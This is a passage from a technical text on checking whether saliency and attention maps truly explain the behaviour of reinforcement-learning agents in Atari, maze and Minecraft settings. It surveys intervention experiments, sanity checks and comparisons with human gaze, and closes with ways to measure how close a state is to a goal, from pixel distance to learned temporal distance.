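Overlaps are a problem because a pixel can count toward only one object. Beylier and colleagues avoid this by leaving out frames with overlaps, but that may remove decisive moments, such as a ghost catching the player in Ms. Pac-Man. Because all objects must also be present, the profile does not cover situations in which one is missing.

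The measured shares also depend on the saliency method. In custom Pong, gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and blurring all placed more than 60% of the saliency on the background, while relevance propagation placed most of it on the objects. Beylier and colleagues count this in favour of relevance propagation, but a sharper map is not necessarily more accurate. In Breakout, SmoothGrad also placed more saliency on the bricks for A2C and PPO agents than the other methods did. The main findings varied less than the exact shares. All four methods showed that DQN and QR-DQN agents strongly preferred the bricks, and all four gave the same preferred ball for each version of Pong.

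That agreement matters because maps from the positive-only variant of relevance propagation can become almost independent of a network's upper layers, as Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) showed in *When Explanations Lie*. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries, and a long product of such matrices turns almost any starting pattern into the same final pattern. In a deep image classifier, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photo were nearly identical. The Atari network is much shallower, and the 2024 study found neurons that highlighted different objects under this variant, so the patterns had not become identical. An inspector can check a particular agent with the randomisation test that Huber and colleagues applied to perturbation maps. If a profile hardly changes when the upper layers are randomised, it mostly reflects the lower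 layers and the screen's appearance.

No one can yet settle such disagreements by checking the maps against a trained agent's true workings, because those are unknown. To test methods where the answer is known, *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) presents a version of the Atari console that gradients can pass through. It exactly reproduces the memory and screen of 64 games. Researchers can use it to check whether a gradient-based method correctly traces a pixel back to the joystick or to a byte of the game's code. A method that fails this test would deserve little trust on an agent, but passing would not guarantee that it works on a neural network.

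## Testing whether the agent uses what it attends to

An attention map that is bright on an object does not by itself show that the agent acts as it does because of that object. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contains a typical example of such a map. Its agent, STICA, breaks each scene down into objects, and the attention weights behind its value estimate fell on the green button or cylinder that brings the reward. The paper concludes that the value network attends "exclusively" to these targets. Versions of the agent that lacked one of two components spread their attention over other objects or the background, so the design clearly affects the map. But the map doesn't show whether the value estimate depends on the button. The direct way to test that is to move the button and check whether the estimate changes.

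The conclusion can be wrong even when the map is accurate, because later layers may ignore what the attention module passes on. If a head puts 0.8 of its weight on the key in the maze, but the next layer multiplies the head's output by almost zero, the key hardly affects the agent's actions even though it is bright on the map. *STAR* reports a related result for a robot policy. The method changes the policy's hidden states while the policy runs, yet the attention maps of layers 13, 16 and 18 looked much the same as without the change. The share of attention on the task object also stayed close to its usual value, so someone who had only the maps would not have noticed the change.

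Earlier layers mix information between squares, so a map that is bright on the key may also reflect the agent's use of information about the door.

Finally, something else may cause both the attention map and the action. Suppose the agent has memorised to turn left at step 12, and the same memory directs an attention head to the key at that step. The map then highlights the key before every left turn, but moving the key would not change the turn.

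### A survey of 46 claims

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) checked how often researchers test the conclusions they draw from saliency maps. They reviewed 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map, including attention maps, and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. In all 46, researchers took the bright areas to be the agent's focus. In 40, they also explained the agent's behaviour, and only 3 claims came with an experiment.

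Two of these experiments altered the game. In Ms. Pac-Man, researchers placed an extra pellet next to a path the agent had taken in training, but the agent left it there. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of ships upside down, but the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear them. In the third experiment, researchers suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low, so they ran more episodes and confirmed that it mostly died of suffocation.

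None of the nine claims about built-in attention came with a test. These include the claims by Mott and colleagues about trip-wires and the scanning of future paths, because their experiment of pasting fish into Seaquest tested a different point. The sample is lopsided, since 17 of the 46 claims come from the paper by Yang and colleagues on region-sensitive Rainbow. Two of the 11 papers tested a claim, which is a higher share than the 7% of claims tested but still low.

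Some claims were also too vague to test. One was that a Seaquest agent notices a diver but has "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could disprove this. Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form for such claims: *these objects* are salient, so the agent has learned *this representation*, which results in *this behaviour*. The diver claim could become "divers are salient, so the agent has learned to treat them like enemies, which results in shooting at any diver in range". A researcher can test that by putting divers and enemies in the same places and counting the shots at each.

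### Changing the game state instead of the pixels

Perturbation saliency is a kind of experiment that changes the picture, for example by blurring it, and records the effect. Atrey and colleagues explain that this is not enough, because a game draws each frame from its internal state and blurring changes the frame but not the state. The result is a picture that the game would never draw, and the network's response to it may reveal little about normal play.

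Blurring an object also leaves the game state unchanged. The next frame shows the object in its old place, so the researcher sees the blur affect only one decision. If the researcher instead moves an enemy in the game state, the game draws an ordinary frame with the enemy in its new place and continues from there, so the researcher can see whether the agent dodges, survives and scores.

Atrey and colleagues call a change to the state a "fat-hand" intervention when it affects more than the researcher intends. Their example is teleporting the player, which changes its distance to everything else on the board. They prefer changes that preserve the concept in question. For example, mirroring a symmetrical board moves a tunnel from the right side to the left but keeps it a tunnel.

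For their own experiments, they used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the game state directly. They trained A2C agents without memory on Breakout and on Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. After each change to the game state, they computed saliency maps in three ways: with gradients, by blurring, and by masking whole objects.

#### The Breakout tunnel

Saliency maps of Breakout agents are often bright on the tunnels the agents dig through the bricks. A popular explanation is that the agents have learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the saliency should follow a tunnel when it moves.

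Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and found that saliency on the tunnel weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left. They then tried mirroring the bricks alone, or the bricks, ball and paddle together. The original pattern did not reappear. They conclude that the tunnel and the saliency seemed linked because both depended on location.

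This is strong evidence against the agent having a general concept of tunnels. But the agent could have learned to aim at gaps in one part of the wall, which would also produce saliency that depends on location. The experiment measured saliency on the altered screens, not where the agent sent the ball, so it does not settle this narrower claim.

#### The Amidar score

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues proposed that the agent uses the score as a guide to its route. The game is deterministic, so a given score could tell the agent how far it has got along a memorised path. They altered the displayed score in four ways:

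- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at one value for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and letting it fall by 1 to 20 points per step

They ran each version 50 times for 1,000 steps. In all four, the reward differed from normal, typically because the agent died early. Yet the saliency of the score followed almost the same curve as in the unaltered game. With object masking, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was only 0.041 to 0.274.

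(Their text calls these correlations insignificant for all but one intervention, while their table shows three of the four as significant. It matters little, because the calculation treats 1,000 consecutive steps as independent, which exaggerates significance.)

The result also supports the maps' marking of the score as important, since changing the score affected the agent's play. But the maps could not show what the agent used the score for. The intervention does not fully settle this either, because an unfamiliar number such as 3,000 might disrupt the network whether or not the agent uses the score to track where it is in the game.

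#### The Amidar enemies

Enemies close to the player seemed more salient than distant ones, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify and avoid nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues measured distance and saliency over 1,000 frames of ordinary play. They then moved salient enemies closer to the player or further away.

With object masking, there was no consistent relation in ordinary play and practically none after the intervention, where correlations ran from −0.063 to 0.039. The impression gained from watching was simply wrong. The blur maps are more instructive:

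| Enemy | Correlation of distance and saliency in ordinary play | Correlation after moving the enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

In ordinary play, all five correlations are negative, as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers set the distance themselves, only the first enemy's correlation stayed negative, and it was weak. Most of the original pattern probably came from something that tends to accompany closeness in ordinary play, perhaps the part of the board where encounters happen. As with the tunnel, the researchers measured saliency, not whether the agent avoided the enemies, so the agent may still be good at dodging.

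Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses, but that explanations need further evidence. In their experiments, a map could mislead when the explanation seemed obvious. The experiments cover one learning algorithm and two games, so they do not show how often this happens.

### The dispute over attention in language models

Language model researchers debated the same problem in 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks with an attention layer on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They compared each word's attention weight with two other measures of its importance, the gradient and the change in output when the word is left out. On IMDb film reviews, the rank correlation of attention was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leaving words out, where 1 would mean that both measures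 ranked the words in the same order. On most datasets, the other two measures agreed considerably better with each other than with attention.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights and left the rest of the network unchanged. In one negative review, the network had attended to the word "waste". Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. A targeted search also found weights that concentrated on "was" and gave the same prediction. They argue that highlighting "waste" is misleading if highlighting "was" fits the prediction equally well.

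They suspected the recurrent layer was the cause, because it mixes information from all the words before the attention step. When they replaced it with a layer that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 on the film reviews.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a network does not choose its attention weights freely. A trained part of the network computes them, and Jain and Wallace had bypassed that part and picked new weights separately for each text. They also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false. They proposed four tests of their own:

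- Replace the learned weights with equal ones and retrain. On two news datasets, this lowered the score (on a scale from 0 to 1) by less than 0.01, so attention had hardly mattered there and its weights could not explain much. On a task of detecting diabetes from hospital records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- Train eight copies from different random starts to see how much the weights vary anyway. On short film reviews, they varied little. For patients without diabetes, they varied so much that the alternative weights of Jain and Wallace were less surprising.
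- Give the weights to a simpler network that reads each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, it scored 0.753 with the original network's weights, 0.699 with weights that it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights. The original weights therefore contain real information about which words matter.
- Train a complete second network to make the same predictions with different attention. This worked to a degree, but the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found, and in most tasks they were poor guides for the simpler network.

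Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a decision depends on the kind of explanation one wants. Attention can provide a plausible account, but the second networks they trained show that it isn't necessarily the only faithful one.

#### What applies to agents

The point about mixing applies fully to agents, and so do the arguments about alternative weights. The agent of Mott and colleagues shows why both sides were partly right. Each of its heads uses 540 weights to produce an answer of 184 numbers. Keeping the answer and the total weight fixed imposes 185 conditions, so the weights could change in at least 355 independent directions without affecting the answer. Very different maps can therefore produce the same answer. However, each head computes its weights from a query of only 72 numbers, so the agent could never produce most of those maps.

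Agents also allow a stricter test. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that many different attention weights can easily produce the same single output, such as "positive". An agent's behavior is harder to match because it often chooses among several actions, and small errors can add up over an episode. An inspector can shuffle the agent's attention weights at every step and let it keep playing. Mott and colleagues ran a milder version of this test by deleting small weights. An agent trained with equal attention weights is just as useful a baseline. If it scores as well as the original, the original's attention maps are unlikely to explain its success.

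Later work has not produced a general answer. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides relied mainly on experiments, and it cites a 2022 overview that found the answer depends heavily on the task. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several methods that improve on raw weights, such as training networks to use fewer non-zero weights and accounting for the length of the vectors being weighted. The latter method is easy to apply to an agent. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.08, while a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 2 contributes 0.4. The raw map would show the first vector as four times brighter, though the second contributes five times as much.

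### Maps from randomised networks

Before testing a claim about an agent, an inspector should know whether the mapping method responds to what the agent has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two checks for image classifiers. One replaces the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps at each stage. The other trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels. That network can only memorise the labels, so a method that reflects learned relationships should produce different maps for it than for the original network.

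Plain gradients passed both checks. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave nearly the same maps no matter how much of the network was randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that requires no training. They looked convincing because the edges in a picture usually belong to the objects a viewer expects to see.

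After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of the network, a viewer could still make out the bird in maps made by multiplying the gradient by the input, because the input image dominated the product. The positive and negative values, however, no longer matched the original map. The effect was especially strong in images with a black background, where most pixels are zero. Many Atari screens are like this, so such a map may outline every object on the screen regardless of what the agent has learned.

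Huber and colleagues ran the first check on Atari agents and found one suspicious result besides the blur method's insensitivity to the output layer. LIME, which divides the screen into patches and gives each patch a single value, produced similar maps for trained and randomised agents according to one of three similarity measures. That measure compares edges, and the patches had the same edges in every map. LIME probably did respond to the weights in a way that the measure did not detect.

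A sound method can therefore fail the check, a problem that *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) discusses more generally. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome also depends on the task. Its experiments used images containing several objects and networks trained to respond to different ones. On these tasks, even guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Researchers can make a similar comparison with agents by training two on the same screens with different rewards, as Beylier and colleagues did in custom Pong, and checking whether the maps differ as the rewards do.

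Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the trained weights and still suggest the wrong explanation, as gradients did in Amidar. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) refers to a study in which standard analyses of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper notes that several ways of interpreting networks, even some causal analyses, can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It is therefore worth running the whole inspection, including any interventions, on an untrained agent too.

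### Comparing the map with human gaze

Another common check is whether an agent attends to the same places as a skilled human. Most Atari studies that make this comparison use Atari-HEAD, a dataset of eye movements from people who played almost frame by frame, so they had time to look carefully. Nikulin and colleagues compared their agent's built-in attention maps with these recordings and found that they matched significantly better than random.

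In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) applied blur saliency to PPO agents in six games. Agents reach situations that skilled players avoid, so the researchers trained a network to predict where a human would look in any frame. The average correlation between human and agent maps was 0.170 before training and 0.320 after it. About half of the final agreement needs no learning, because an untrained network already responds to conspicuous objects that also attract human eyes.

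During training, similarity to humans and game score rose together, with an average correlation of 0.813. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. In a more informative comparison of six other learning algorithms, the average correlation between score and similarity was 0.631 over five games.

Guo and colleagues also examined the frames just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents' attention maps were less human-like than usual in these frames, and in one example the agent had missed an enemy. But in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps were more human-like just before a loss. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent often attended to the ghost as a human would and ran into it anyway. Agreement with human gaze therefore doesn't show that the agent will act sensibly on what it attends to.

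Disagreement with human gaze is just as ambiguous. People see sharply only in the centre of their vision, so they have to move their eyes, while a network processes the whole frame at once. People also remember things they have already looked at and notice others from the corner of the eye, and eye-tracking records neither. A Seaquest player can glance at the oxygen gauge occasionally and remember the level, but an agent that remembers only a few frames has to keep checking it. Partly for this reason, Guo and colleagues use a second measure that penalises an agent for missing places where humans look but hardly penalises it for attending to additional ones.

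Krauss and Yairi (2025), in *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much gaze leaves out. They trained networks to find the parts of the screen that best predict a player's next action, then compared these with recent gaze. A score of 1 means no better than chance, and a map that covers 5% of the screen and captures 15% of the gaze scores 3. Maps from human play scored 3.75, maps from agents' play scored 3.25, and a blob in the middle of the screen scored 2.92. The score for human play was not significantly different, statistically, from the agents' score or the blob's. "Better than random" is thus a weak standard for a gaze comparison, because much of the action takes place in the middle of the screen.

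Krauss and Yairi also trained agents that received only some of the screen's features. Agents given the 16% that best predicted human actions played about as well as agents given all the features, but agents given the 16% that humans looked at played poorly in all six games. An agent that copied human gaze exactly would therefore lack information it needs. A gaze comparison is best used to find frames worth testing, as Guo and colleagues also recommend.

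### A protocol for testing a claim

The following steps combine the advice of Atrey and colleagues with the controls from the language-model dispute.

1. **Write the claim so that it can fail.** Name the object, what the agent has supposedly learned about it and the resulting behaviour. "The agent is aware of the guard" fits almost anything. "The agent avoids the corridor where the guard stands" can turn out to be false.
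2. **Predict the change.** Before running the test, write down its direction, its size and the result that would refute the claim.
3. **Change the attended object, then an unattended control.** The control should have a similar size and move a similar distance. It shows how strongly the agent reacts to any unusual arrangement, as the score display did when Beylier and colleagues recoloured parts of Breakout.
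4. **Repeat the test in many states and on several agents trained from different random seeds.** A thousand frames from one agent say a lot about that agent and little about the next training run.
5. **Report the effect on action probabilities and on outcomes.** A standard measure for the probabilities is half the sum of the absolute changes, $\tfrac12\sum_a |p(a) - p'(a)|$. Include states in which the agent is undecided, since the VPT ablations had little effect when it was sure of its action. For outcomes, let the agent play on and record what happens.

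Beylier and colleagues followed much of this in their two-ball test. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions work badly on agents with memory, because the agent may remember earlier ones. Making each change in a new episode is safer.

#### An invented test

Suppose the maze has a junction with a corridor on each side, and a guard stands in the left one. The agent usually turns right. One of its attention heads puts 0.60 of its weight on the guard and 0.02 on a barrel next to the guard.

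The claim is that the guard's salience shows the agent has learned to locate him and therefore takes the other corridor. If so, moving the guard to the right corridor should lower the probability of turning right by at least 0.30, while moving the barrel there should change it by less than 0.05. The inspector tests five agents with equally bright maps, each in 200 versions of the junction. The agents can only turn left or right, so the change in one probability is the whole effect.

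| Agent | Probability of turning right, original | Guard moved | Barrel moved | Guard effect minus barrel effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.80 | −0.49 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.79 | −0.44 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.83 | −0.55 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.74 | −0.42 |

For agent 1, the guard's effect is 0.31 − 0.82 = −0.51 and the barrel's is 0.80 − 0.82 = −0.02, a difference of −0.49. The average difference over the five agents is −0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.64 to −0.14. The main finding is that the claim holds for four agents and fails for agent 4, which the average doesn't show.

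The outcomes support the same conclusion. When the inspector lets the episodes continue, moving the guard raises the share in which the guard catches the agent from 8% to 13% for the four agents, and from 14% to 52% for agent 4. Agent 4's attention map was no different from the others', but the agent may simply turn right out of habit, which would work well if the guard usually stood on the left in training.

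The test shows that four agents use the guard's position, but not that they receive it through this head. To check whether they do, the inspector can set the head's weight on the guard to zero, rescale the remaining weights and compare the action probabilities again. If agent 1 still turns right with a probability of 0.80, most of the information about the guard reaches the policy by another route. The same experiment would help show whether the Generals.io agent uses the head that narrows down the enemy's position to direct its armies.

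#### What a null result means

If moving the guard has no visible effect, the first thing to check is whether the confidence interval includes the predicted effect. Suppose the predicted effect is −0.30 and the measured average is −0.05. A confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.20 just includes the prediction, so the test was too small to decide. An interval from −0.08 to −0.02 would refute the claim because it excludes the prediction.

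Even a precise null result applies only to the change the inspector made. The agent may have a second cue, such as an alarm light that stays on in the left corridor, and the inspector can test for this by switching off the light as well. The agent may also remember where the guard stood before, which the inspector can test by moving the guard before the episode begins. Finally, attention to the guard may affect the value estimate, in which case the predicted return will change while the action stays the same. The inspector can check this by recording the value estimate.

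It also helps to include a change that must have an effect, such as walling off the right corridor. If the agent still tries to turn right, either the test set-up is faulty or the agent ignores the screen at this point. If it reacts to the wall but not to the guard, the null result is much stronger evidence that the guard's position does not affect its choice here.

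## Choosing a measure of similarity between the current state and the goal

A goal-similarity measure should usually rank states by temporal distance, the number of steps the agent still needs to reach the goal. An inspector who knows the rules of the game can compute this number exactly, and one with recorded play can train a network to estimate it. An inspector with neither has to use a simpler comparison, which will be wrong in predictable cases.

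A small maze without a key or a door contains two such places:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | Exit | | Top of the ledge | | Head of the stairs |
| Lower row | Dead end | | Foot of the ledge | | Foot of the stairs |

The agent moves freely along each row, one cell per step. A wall separates the rows except at column 5, where stairs lead up and down, and at column 3, where the agent can drop from a ledge but not climb back up. The dead end lies directly below the exit, but an agent standing there needs 9 steps to reach the exit: 4 to the stairs, 1 to climb them and 4 back along the upper row.

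### Comparing pixels, positions and board cells

The simplest measures need only the goal state itself. For pictures, one can average the squared difference between each pixel $x_i$ of the current screen and the same pixel $g_i$ of the goal screen:

$$D(x, g) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (x_i - g_i)^2$$

For positions, the usual choice is the straight-line distance, and for board games the number of cells that hold the wrong piece. This is how the maze looks to two of these measures:

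| Cell | Steps to the exit | Cells that differ from the goal picture | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the ledge | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Head of the stairs | 4 | 2 | 4.00 |
| Foot of the ledge | 7 | 2 | 2.24 |
| Dead end | 9 | 2 | 1.00 |

The pixel comparison can't show which states are closer to the goal here. The goal picture shows the agent on the exit, so every other state differs from it in exactly two cells, the one where the agent is and the one where it should be. In a real game, a scrolling background or a changing score display can also cause larger pixel differences than the ones that matter.

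Straight-line distance ranks the dead end as the closest of the four cells to the exit, although it is the farthest by walking distance. It ranks the head of the stairs as the farthest, although it is the second closest by walking distance. By this measure, an agent taking the shortest route from the dead end to the exit appears to move away from the exit for its first four steps. Straight-line distance works well in open terrain and takes very little computation.

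Counting wrong cells fails when a player has to disturb correct pieces to finish. A Rubik's Cube one quarter turn from solved has 12 stickers on the wrong faces. A cube on which only three edge pieces have traded places has at most 6, but it takes several turns to solve.

### Counting steps with the rules of the game

If the rules are known, a search backward from the goal gives the exact temporal distance. The exit gets 0. Every cell from which a single move leads to the exit gets 1, every remaining cell one move from those gets 2, and so on. The search has to follow moves in reverse. The top of the ledge gets 2, but its foot gets 7 instead of 3, because no move leads from the foot to the top and the shortest route goes by the stairs.

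In a maze with a key and a door, the search has to run over states rather than cells, since the same cell is much farther from the exit when the agent has no key. The number of states grows quickly, so a search can cover every state of a small maze but not of Minecraft. In a game with chance events, the number of steps varies and can only be given as an average or a distribution. The result is also the step count for a perfect player, so an agent that has never learned to use the stairs will not finish in 7 steps from the foot of the ledge.

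### Similarity of embeddings

If the inspector has an image of the goal $g$ and a trained encoder $f$, the obvious ways to compare the current state $s$ with the goal are the cosine similarity of their embeddings and the Euclidean distance between them, $\lVert f(s) - f(g) \rVert$. Both depend on what the encoder has learned, and few encoders learn embeddings whose distances reflect the number of steps between states.

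Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, examined what this does to the Euclidean distance. They used LeWorldModel, a network that encodes each screen as a vector and predicts the next vector from the agent's action. A planner tries out action sequences in the model and chooses the one whose predicted outcome lies closest to the encoded goal. For a state $X_k$ that comes $k$ steps before a goal $Y$ in the same episode, the average squared distance splits into two parts:

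$$\mathbb{E}\lVert X_k - Y \rVert^2 = B(k) - 2\,q(k)$$

$B(k)$ depends on how spread out the states and the goals are and how far apart their averages are, and it hardly changes with $k$. The other term, $q(k)$, measures how strongly the state and the goal vary together. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so $q$ is large for them, but it levels off as the gap between frames grows, so the distance levels off too.

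In an invented example, each state is a single number with a variance of 1, and its correlation with the goal's number is $0.8^k$ at $k$ steps from the goal. The average squared distance between the two numbers is then $2 - 2 \times 0.8^k$. This is 0.40 at one step and 0.72 at two, but 1.977 at 20 steps and 1.982 at 21, a difference that even a little noise will hide.

Yu and Ye checked this on recorded runs in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze, and FourRoom, a navigation task with four rooms. They compared pairs of states about 100 steps before a goal, with one state five steps nearer to the goal than the other. The nearer state had the smaller Euclidean distance to the goal in 53% of comparisons in AntMaze and 50% in FourRoom, where guessing would give 50%. With such an encoder, if the measured similarity barely changes at the start of an episode, that may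 only mean the goal is still too far away for the measure to reflect progress.

#### Scoring a game image against a goal in words

When the goal is given only as a sentence, it can be compared with the current screen using CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and their captions. CLIP embeds images and text in the same space, so the cosine similarity between the screen and the sentence can serve as a score. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adapted CLIP to Minecraft as MineCLIP, which became the best-known example in games.

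One measure of similarity comes from a model trained on 640,000 clips of 16 seconds each, paired with the words spoken in them. The clips were sampled from more than 730,000 narrated Minecraft videos on YouTube. The model learns to match each clip with its own transcript and not with the others. During play, it embeds the agent's last 16 frames and compares them with the goal sentence. One version averages the frame embeddings, and another passes them through two attention layers, which can take the frames' order into account.

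The reward is not the raw similarity. *FOUNDER* (2025), which uses MineCLIP as a baseline, gives the formula

$$r = \max\left(P_G - \frac{1}{N_T},\; 0\right)$$

where $P_G$ is the probability that the clip belongs to the goal sentence and not to one of the other sentences supplied, and $N_T$ is the total number of sentences. With 32 sentences, guessing would give 0.03. A clip with $P_G = 0.20$ earns 0.17, and one with $P_G = 0.02$ earns nothing. The score therefore depends on the competing sentences, and it is flat at zero wherever the match is worse than a guess.

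MineCLIP worked as a training signal on many tasks. Agents trained with its attention version, plus a reward for success, hunted a cow in 83.5% of episodes, compared with 48.3% for agents trained with a hand-written reward. For shearing a sheep, the success rate was 12.1% with MineCLIP and 52.3% with the hand-written reward. Fan and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of reward across eight such tasks, but results varied so much between training runs that there could still be a large difference. Agents trained with the original CLIP failed at all eight tasks, and Fan and colleagues suspect this is because Minecraft's blocky animals look too unlike real ones.

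MineCLIP's scores also closely matched human judgments of whether a task was finished. Human judges assembled 100 successful and 100 failed episodes for each of four open-ended tasks, such as digging a hole. Applying a threshold to MineCLIP's score reproduced their labels with F1 scores of 97 to 100 out of 100.

Telling a finished task from a failed one is easier than telling which of two unfinished states is closer to the goal, and a progress measure has to do the harder job. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, tested it with 100 pairs of frames per task. This is the percentage of pairs in which each model picked the frame closer to the goal:

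| Task | CLIP | MineCLIP | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 50 | 45 | 82 |
| Milk a cow | 62 | 56 | 78 |
| Shear a sheep | 64 | 55 | 80 |
| Hunt a cow | 59 | 39 | 76 |

With 100 pairs, chance alone can move a result by about 10 points, so MineCLIP did no better than guessing. The test was somewhat unfair because MineCLIP was trained on video clips but tested on single frames. Gemini 2.0 Flash is a general vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in words, and it has no special training on Minecraft. Google released it in 2024, so newer models may well do better.

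Such models have largely taken MineCLIP's place. Chen and colleagues ask the model which of two frames is closer to the goal and train a small network on its answers, which avoids a slow query at every step. One version of the network gives each state a score $r$, fitted so that

$$P(i \text{ is closer than } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}}$$

Scores of 2 and 1 would give a probability of 0.73. A second version compares the current frame with the one 16 steps earlier, instead of scoring single states, and classifies the change as progress, regress or neither.

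The second version can handle tasks that scores for single states can't represent. One task required the agent to keep moving clockwise around a circular track. Each place would need a higher score than the one before it, which is impossible over a full lap. Agents that received scores for single states failed to learn the task, while agents that received comparisons succeeded. Scores can also drift as the network trains. When Chen and colleagues scored the same expert episode with networks from two stages of training, the score curves differed considerably, but the summed comparisons were much more similar. An inspector who wants to compare episodes should therefore freeze the scoring network first.

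*SIMA 2* (2025) uses Gemini to rate an agent that plays many commercial games. Gemini watches the video of a whole episode and rates it from 0 to 100 against the instruction, with 50 or more counting as success. This produces a single score per episode rather than a curve over time. The researchers adjusted the rating instructions until the scores matched human preferences on a small set of videos. The rating also penalises unnecessary actions, so an agent can complete the task and still score low.

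Any similarity score between a frame and a text goal needs to be checked on frames whose order is known, because its errors can be systematic. In a robot task where the goal was to open a drawer, CLIP picked the frame closer to the goal in only 7% of pairs, so its score evidently fell as the drawer opened. *ARM-FM* (2025) reports that an agent made no progress in the key-and-door maze when it was rewarded with CLIP's similarity to a goal sentence. The sentence described the agent as a red triangle that had opened the door and reached the green square.

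#### Embeddings shaped by rewards

Two states can also count as similar because they lead to the same rewards. Bisimulation metrics build on this idea. For a game and a policy without randomness, the distance between two states is the difference between their immediate rewards plus the discounted distance between the states that follow:

$$d(s_1, s_2) = |r_1 - r_2| + \gamma\, d(s_1', s_2')$$

Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to pairs of a state and a goal. The reward is 1 for every step that ends in the goal state and 0 otherwise, so two pairs are close if the agent would succeed equally soon in both, even when the goals look different, as with dicing a carrot and dicing a radish. They train a network $\phi(s,g)$ so that the distances between its outputs satisfy the equation.

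To measure closeness to a goal, an inspector can compare the pair $(s, g)$ with $(g, g)$, in which the agent has already reached the goal. For an agent that walks to the exit by the shortest route and waits there, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the distance between the two pairs is 1.00 at the top of the ledge, 2.71 at the head of the stairs, 4.69 at the foot of the ledge and 5.70 at the dead end, which is the correct order.

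However, the measure needs rewards and a policy as well as recorded states, and it is only as informative as the policy is competent. For an agent that never finds the stairs, the foot of the ledge and the dead end both lead to zero reward forever. Both are then at a distance of $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$ from the goal, and a step from either one toward the stairs does not change that distance.

### Learning temporal distance from recorded play

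Recorded play already contains the labels for temporal distance. If an agent was in one state at step 20 and in another at step 70, the second was 50 steps from the first. Any later state can serve as the goal, whether or not the agent was trying to reach it. A single episode of 1,000 states therefore yields 499,500 pairs. A network trained to predict the number of steps between the states in each pair can also estimate it for states that never appeared in the same episode.

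The labels are based on the recorded play rather than the layout of the maze, so they will be too high if the agent wandered. The pairs also leave out goals that the agent never reached, and a network trained only on these pairs may place such goals anywhere.

#### ChronoSRL

Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *ChronoSRL*, deal with both reached and unreached goals. Their method trains goal-conditioned agents without any hand-written reward, and temporal distance is part of the network that evaluates actions. One encoder $\phi$ takes the state and the next two actions $a$, and another, $\psi$, takes the goal. The distance is $d = \lVert \phi(s,a) - \psi(g) \rVert$. If the agent reached the goal after $\tau$ steps, the target for this distance is

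$$d_{\text{target}} = -\tau \ln \gamma$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, $-\ln \gamma$ is about 0.01005, so a goal 50 steps away has a target distance of 50 × 0.01005 ≈ 0.50. Turning the distance back into a discount gives $e^{-0.50} \approx 0.61$, which is $0.99^{50}$, the factor by which a reward 50 steps away shrinks. A distance of 1 corresponds to about 100 steps. (In the experiments the discount factor was 0.999, so 1 meant about 1,000 steps.)

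Training combines two penalties for the distances. The time loss grows with the gap between $d$ and its target. The separation loss applies to goals that the agent did not reach within a window of $W$ steps, and to goals taken from other episodes:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{sep}} = \max\big(0,\; -W \ln\gamma - d\big)$$

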